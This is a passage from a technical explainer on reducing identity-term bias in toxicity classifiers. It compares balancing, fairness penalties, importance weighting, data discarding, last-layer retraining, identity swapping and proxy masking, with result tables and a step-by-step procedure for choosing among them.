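If a gap remains after balancing, a natural next step is to keep the balanced data and add a penalty, commonly one based on statistical parity or equalized odds, but this can make matters worse. Veitch and colleagues show that the right choice of penalty depends on how the data came about. Equalized odds suits label-first data, and also text-first data if selection alone created a purely spurious link between the label and the group. Statistical parity suits text-first data if the label and the group have a common cause. In their experiments with reviews, using the statistical parity penalty on label-first data made the model's predictions more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording.

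Joint balancing can make a previously suitable penalty encourage bias. In the invented example where annotators caused the link, 10% of the comments about every group were originally attacks. A classifier that flagged only attacks would therefore flag 10% of the comments about each group and satisfy the first penalty. After the 900 additions, attacks make up 5.3% of the comments about the group, so the same classifier flags 5.3% there and 10% elsewhere, and is now penalized. One way to satisfy the penalty is to flag some harmless comments about the group, which is the bias the team wanted to remove.

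Schrouff and colleagues observed this interference on the Amazon reviews. When they trained on the original data with a medium or strong setting of the first penalty, accuracy stayed steady as they varied the link in the test data. On the jointly balanced data, medium settings made accuracy less steady, and overall accuracy was lower at similar settings. They recommend using the penalty without balancing first for such text-first data.

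Combining balancing with a penalty can help or hurt. On the plain digits it made little difference, and on the entangled ones the second penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy. With a second hidden factor, however, the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, so balancing alone was better. These tests used penalties that compare whole groups of texts, so they don't show whether balancing interferes with logit pairing. A team considering both methods should therefore train three versions, with balancing, with the penalty and with both, and compare their worst-group accuracy on labelled comments that none of them used in training.

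## Choosing between new data, reweighting and changes to training

Supplementation and swapping both create new training texts. The main alternative, instance weighting, keeps the existing texts and makes some count more than others in training. Zhang and colleagues proposed it for this problem in a paper that also criticises supplementation for its cost and swapping for its nonsensical copies. Most of the evidence for weighting comes from their own comparisons.

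### The training set as a biased sample

Zhang and colleagues imagine an ideal collection of texts, with probabilities Q, in which group and label are unrelated. Social prejudice then selects which of those texts end up in the real training set, with probabilities P. Let S = 1 mean that a text gets in. They make four assumptions:

1. P(·) = Q(· | S = 1). The training set contains the selected texts and nothing else.
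2. Q(Y | Z) = Q(Y). In the ideal collection, the group gives no information about the label.
3. Q(S = 1 | X, Y, Z) = Q(S = 1 | Y, Z) > 0. Selection depends on the label and the group but not on the rest of the text, and every combination has some chance of getting in.
4. P(Z) = Q(Z). Selection does not change how often texts mention each group.

Each text then gets the weight

w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

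Each text's weight, w, is the share its label should have, Q(y), divided by the share that label actually has among texts about the same group. Nobody can observe Q(y), so Zhang and colleagues use the label's overall share in the training data. This makes w the same as the joint-balancing weight, which is 0.17 for a toxic comment containing "gay" and 2.12 for a harmless one. These weights bring the toxic share of comments containing "gay" to 9.6% without any new text.

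Under these assumptions, 1/w is how likely each kind of comment was to be selected, relative to the average comment. Toxic comments containing "gay" were 6.0 times as likely to be selected, and harmless comments containing it were 0.47 times as likely.

The proof shows that w converts probabilities in the training set into probabilities in the ideal collection. By assumption 1, P(y | z) is the same as Q(y | z, S = 1), which Bayes' rule expands to

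P(y | z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) Q(y | z) / Q(S = 1 | z)

Assumption 2 replaces Q(y | z) with Q(y), and assumption 4 replaces Q(S = 1 | z) with Q(S = 1). Dividing Q(y) by the result gives

w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

By assumption 3, adding the text x to the condition changes nothing, so the denominator is also Q(S = 1 | x, y, z). Bayes' rule and assumption 1 turn that into P(x, y, z) Q(S = 1) / Q(x, y, z), and therefore

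w = Q(x, y, z) / P(x, y, z)

Let Δ be the error of any classifier on a text, by any measure. Its weighted average over the training set is

Σ P(x, y, z) × w × Δ = Σ Q(x, y, z) × Δ

The right-hand side is the average error on the ideal collection, which is what the team wants to minimise but has no data for.

Assumption 4 matters least. Zhang and colleagues show that without it the weighted data still have the right probability of each label for a given text, as long as the text mentions the group. Assumption 3 is the most doubtful. It fails if annotators or the sampling favoured particular kinds of comment about a group, and all joint balancing shares this weakness. Assumption 2 is a choice about what the label should mean, and it doesn't suit a definition of sexism that covers only women.

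In their toxicity experiments, Zhang and colleagues included comment length in Z, just as Dixon and colleagues took length into account when choosing what data to add. Many of the resulting cells are nearly empty, so Zhang and colleagues estimated P(y | z) with random forests, which average many decision trees. They predicted each part of the data from the other parts so that a comment's own label could not influence its weight.

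The weights only help groups covered by the identity labels used to compute them. In the forum comments, "gay" originally appeared in 1.29% of toxic comments and 0.35% of all comments. After weighting, the figures were 0.39% and 0.34%. The gap for "American" didn't shrink (2.70% and 2.11% before weighting, 2.76% and 2.13% after), probably because the dataset's identity labels don't include nationality.

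### What the weights cost

Uneven weights lose information, and a standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is the number of equally weighted texts that would give an average of the same precision. For the 868 "gay" comments it is about 450, so weighting loses nearly half the information. The loss is much smaller where the skew is milder. The effective sample size is 160 for the 202 "homosexual" comments and 1,110 for the 1,123 "black" comments.

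The effective size can also make the data seem more adequate than they are. Suppose 100 comments contain a term and one of them is toxic. That comment gets a weight of 9.6, and the classifier learns what abuse against the group looks like from that comment alone. If none of the comments is toxic, there is nothing to reweight and the formula divides by zero, so the only remedy is to add new text.

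A team can also combine supplementation with reweighting. Adding 868 harmless comments containing "gay", a fifth of what full supplementation requires, lowers the toxic share to 28.7%. Weighting toxic comments by 0.33 and harmless ones by 1.27 then corrects the remaining imbalance. The effective sample size is about 1,470, around three times that of weighting alone, with only a modest amount of new text. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

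### The three comparisons

Zhang and colleagues compared weighting with gender swapping on 12,097 tweets labelled for sexism, and with supplementation on the Wikipedia and forum comments. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Data | Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets | none | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| | swapping | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
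| | weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia comments | none | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.413 | 3.673 |
| | supplementation | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.294 | 3.073 |
| | weighting | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.798 | 2.491 |
| Forum comments | none | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.088 | 3.317 |
| | supplementation | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.180 | 3.111 |
| | weighting | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.085 | 2.538 |

On the tweets, both methods significantly reduced the gap in false positives, with no significant difference between them. Swapping was significantly better at evening out false negatives. Weighting had a slightly but significantly higher template AUC than swapping, though not significantly higher than the untreated classifier. An AUC of 0.686 is still poor.

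For the Wikipedia comments, Zhang and colleagues took the first two rows of their results table from Dixon and colleagues, so they ran no significance tests. Weighting beat supplementation by 0.5 on FPED, but adding random texts had changed FPED by almost 0.4. The comparison also doesn't reflect equal effort, because weighting covered all the listed terms while the 4,620 added texts covered only the worst ones.

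On the forum comments, weighting and supplementation both nearly eliminated the gap in false positives. The remaining FPED works out to an average gap per term, across 50 terms, of 0.2 percentage points with weighting and 0.4 with supplementation. The difference between the two methods was not significant. Neither method changed FNED significantly.

Weighting had the lowest ordinary AUC on all three datasets, and the difference was significant on the tweets and the forum comments. Zhang and colleagues say AUC fell on the tweets because weighting removes a biased pattern that helps on a test set with the same bias. This can't fully explain the result on the forum comments, where supplementation removed 94% of FPED and left AUC at 0.928. Uneven weights also discard information, which may account for some of the difference.

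All of these classifiers were convolutional or recurrent networks built on fixed word embeddings, a design that predates pretrained transformers such as BERT. This matters most for weighting, because there are specific reasons to doubt that weights work in large networks.

### Weights and discarding on pretrained models

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training, but that this influence fades if the network can separate the training examples perfectly. Once the network fits every example, the errors are close to zero, and multiplying them by 0.17 or 2.12 makes little difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a small replication with images.

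BERT is large enough to memorise most collections of comments. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained it on CivilComments, a standard version of the forum data, until it fitted the training set almost perfectly. They weighted comments by label rather than by group, so that toxic and harmless comments counted equally. Accuracy on the worst-performing group collapsed during training and ended no higher than without weights. Resampling the comments to the same proportions led to the same collapse. Stopping training early seemed to prevent it, as did discarding some harmless comments before resampling the rest.

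Discarding is the crudest way of balancing data, but it has a real advantage here, since a network can't undo it by training longer. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared it with reweighting on the same data. They divided the comments into four cells, toxic and harmless, with and without a mention of an identity, and either discarded comments until all four cells were the same size or sampled from the cells equally often. The table gives the worst-group accuracy for each version:

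| Training data for BERT | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 61.3% |
| labels equalised by discarding | 51.2% |
| labels equalised by reweighting | 67.5% |
| cells equalised by discarding | 71.8% |
| cells equalised by reweighting | 72.0% |

On CivilComments, discarding data did as well as reweighting while using only 19% of the comments, about 51,000 of 269,000. Across the four datasets that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested, a pass through the data took 5 minutes with discarding, compared with 33 with reweighting. The best reweighted model for CivilComments stopped training after three passes, and choosing when to stop requires a validation set with group labels. When the researchers chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets dropped by 17 points with reweighting and 10 with discarding.

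Unlike the weights Zhang and colleagues derived, which leave the toxic share at 11%, these weights equalise the cells and so raise it to 50%. Much of the gain in the table may therefore come from making toxic comments more common, regardless of group. Reweighting to equalise only the labels produced 6.2 of the 10.7 points. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) likewise attributes the imbalance in CivilComments mainly to the scarcity of toxic comments.

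A team that only wants comments that mention an identity to have the same toxic share as the rest can discard far less data. Identity comments are 16.4% toxic and the others 7.9%, and deleting about 10,000 toxic identity comments would close that gap. These are under 4% of the collection but more than half of its toxic identity comments, so deleting them is a poor choice for any team that also wants to catch such abuse.

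Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, looked more closely at what equal-cell weights do to a pretrained model. The model was DistilBERT, trained on 160,000 forum comments with weights of up to 50. A low BPSN AUC means false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC means missed toxic comments:

| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Harmless comments scored above 0.9 |
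|---|---|---|---|
| gay or lesbian | 0.801 → 0.917 | too few toxic comments | 0% → 6.4% |
| Muslim | 0.823 → 0.910 | too few toxic comments | 0.5% → 5.4% |
| white | 0.780 → 0.884 | 0.948 → 0.830 | 0.5% → 10.4% |

The scores of harmless comments about these groups fell on average, but a minority rose sharply. If a site automatically deleted every comment scoring above 0.9, the weighted classifier would remove more harmless comments about gay people than the ordinary one. The test set has only 129 comments about gay people, so 6.4% is about six comments, though the pattern was the same for all three groups. The classifier ranked comments within each group about as well as before, so the weights mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Surana also tried Group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the largest error. It improved BPSN AUC less than the weighting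 did for seven of the eight groups and made the scores unreliable as probabilities everywhere.

None of these experiments used the milder weights of Zhang and colleagues, so it is unknown whether those weights would do the same harm. They might do less, because the weights for "gay" differ by a factor of 13 and leave the overall toxic share unchanged.

### Retraining only the last layer

Another option takes less compute. It leaves the pretrained network unchanged except for the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score, and retrains that layer on a subset with the same number of examples in each cell. *UNMASK* compares this with six other methods on CivilComments. It gave the highest worst-group accuracy for both models, raising it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa is generally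 the stronger model, but its worst-group accuracy started lower, so better pretraining had not weakened the link between identity and toxicity.

The experiment used no identity labels for training. A language model proposed patterns that might mislead a classifier, a program tested each against the data, and the patterns that passed defined the cells. They covered all eight identities in the test except "male" and "female". This method is useful for a team that doesn't know which terms to list, although the team still needs identity labels to measure the result.

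Discarding, reweighting and last-layer retraining all reach about 72% accuracy in the worst cell, so the choice between them can reasonably depend on convenience. With any of the three, the classifier still misclassifies more than a quarter of the comments in that cell.

### Copies against rebalancing on pretrained models

*On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023) compares identity-swapped copies with rebalanced labels on three pretrained models (ALBERT, BERT and RoBERTa), for gender, race and religion. Swapping improved all three of the paper's fairness measures in seven of the nine combinations of model and characteristic, while rebalancing did so in two. Swapping also raised AUC slightly for every model. RoBERTa's AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.873 with swapping and fell to 0.842 with rebalancing.

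The comparison's design favours swapping in two ways. The same swapping procedure produced both the training copies and the fairness test, so the swapped models were trained on text in the same format as the test. The rebalancing also added altered copies of toxic comments until about half the comments about each group were toxic, the same mistake that raised false positives for Reichert and colleagues. The comparison is good evidence that swapping can work with pretrained models, but weak evidence against balancing at the original toxic share.

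### Hiding identity words and their proxies

Instead of changing the data's proportions, a team can replace all identity terms with one placeholder, a method called blindness. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) found that this reduced the false positive equality difference (FPED) on templates to zero but lowered AUC on the ordinary Wikipedia test from 0.948 to 0.904.

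Masking the words only during training does even less for a pretrained model, which meets them again in live comments and still has its old associations. *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) ranks training-only masking among the weakest methods it compares for this reason. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, suspected that related words were also filling in for the missing ones. Their method, D-BIAS, masks both. It scores each word b by how often it occurs with an identity term a, compared with chance:

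nPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

The result is 1 for words that always occur together, 0 for unrelated words and −1 for words that never meet. D-BIAS masks every word that scores above a threshold with any identity term, and the team picks the threshold by accuracy on validation data. With BERT and the Wikipedia comments, the results were:

| Words masked in training | False positives, templates | False positives, real comments | Accuracy, real comments |
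|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3% | 3.6% | 90.7% |
| identity terms | 7.7% | 3.4% | 90.7% |
| identity terms and proxies | 1.8% | 1.7% | 89.8% |

All three columns are averages across identity terms. The ordinary model flagged every harmless template containing "gay". D-BIAS reduced that to 38% according to the paper's text, but to about 18% according to one of its captions.

The proxies for "gay" include "lesbian" and "sexuality", but also "sucks", "die" and several swear words, because so many comments containing "gay" are abusive. Masking the abusive words hides evidence of toxicity. Accuracy on real comments fell although false positives halved, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments, probably because of this masking. A person should read the list and remove the insults before training.

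### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Liu and Avci's own method leaves the words visible and penalises the classifier for using them. It measures each word's contribution to the score by integrated gradients, which move the input step by step from a blank text to the real comment and add up how much each word changes the score along the way. If aᵢ is the contribution of word i, training minimises

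cross-entropy + λ Σ aᵢ²

where the sum covers only the identity terms and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a convolutional network, FPED on templates fell from 2.77 to 0.01 and FNED from 3.51 to 0.11. AUC on the ordinary test rose from 0.948 to 0.960, so the penalty cost no overall accuracy. The score of "I am gay" dropped from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as for "I am straight".

The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30, or to six with a coarser calculation. Two extra training passes with the penalty also repaired a classifier that had already finished training, but slightly reduced its accuracy. The main drawback, which logit pairing shares, is that the classifier also ignores an identity term when someone uses it as an insult. Liu and Avci acknowledge this, and their templates contain no such cases.

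One of their baselines gave every comment that mentions an identity ten times the normal weight, whether toxic or not, and FPED rose slightly to 2.90. This weighting leaves the toxic share for "gay" at 57.4% and gives the biased examples more influence, so the weight has to depend on the label as well as the group.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice depends on whether the team can retrain the model, how many groups are involved, whether labels stay correct when group terms are swapped, how many examples the smallest combination of group and label has, and how easily the team can find harmless text. The team can establish all of this before spending much.

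1. *Find out whether the model can be retrained.* If it can't, only its instructions and the handling of its scores can change. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the avoidance of retraining as the main advantage of adjusting outputs, but the gains may be small. When Surana set a separate cut-off for each group, the excess error rate for comments about white people went from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and for comments about Muslims it rose from 9.3 to 11.2. With a prompted language model, test matched sentences before repairing anything, because Wang and Song traced most gaps in false positives to the test set. If the team can retrain only the last layer, it should do so on a subset with equal cells and then choose a new cut-off.

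2. *Count the groups and check a sample of swapped copies.* With two groups, and labels that nearly always survive, swapping is the best choice. It evens out both kinds of error and carries the surrounding words across along with the label. With many groups, or with labels such as sexism that depend on the group, use another method.

3. *Count the texts in each combination of group, label and length.* If the smallest cell has at least 50 or so, start with the weights of Zhang and colleagues, which cost only a training run. (Fifty is a rule of thumb. A count of that size is typically off by about seven by chance, and Surana treats smaller groups as too small to measure.) With a pretrained model, stop training when worst-group accuracy on validation data peaks.

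4. *Add text where a cell is too small.* If harmless texts are missing and a source such as an encyclopaedia can supply them, supplementation is cheap and keeps every toxic example at full weight. If toxic texts are missing, the team has to search an archive or generate them, and pay people to check the labels. It can stop well short of an even balance and let weights make up the difference.

5. *Consider a penalty or proxy masking if a gap remains.* Both suit identity terms that people seldom use as insults. For "gay", test them on a set that includes insults before relying on them.

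The Wikipedia comments involve 50 terms, which is too many for swapping to be the main method. "Black" appears in nearly 150 toxic comments and almost a thousand harmless ones, so weighting is enough unless the length bands are very narrow. "Gay" appears in plenty of both kinds, but weighting loses half the information in them, so it makes sense to add several hundred harmless comments first. "Lesbian" appears in only about 15 toxic comments, and weighting can't make them represent the range of abuse that lesbians receive, so that group needs new toxic and harmless text.
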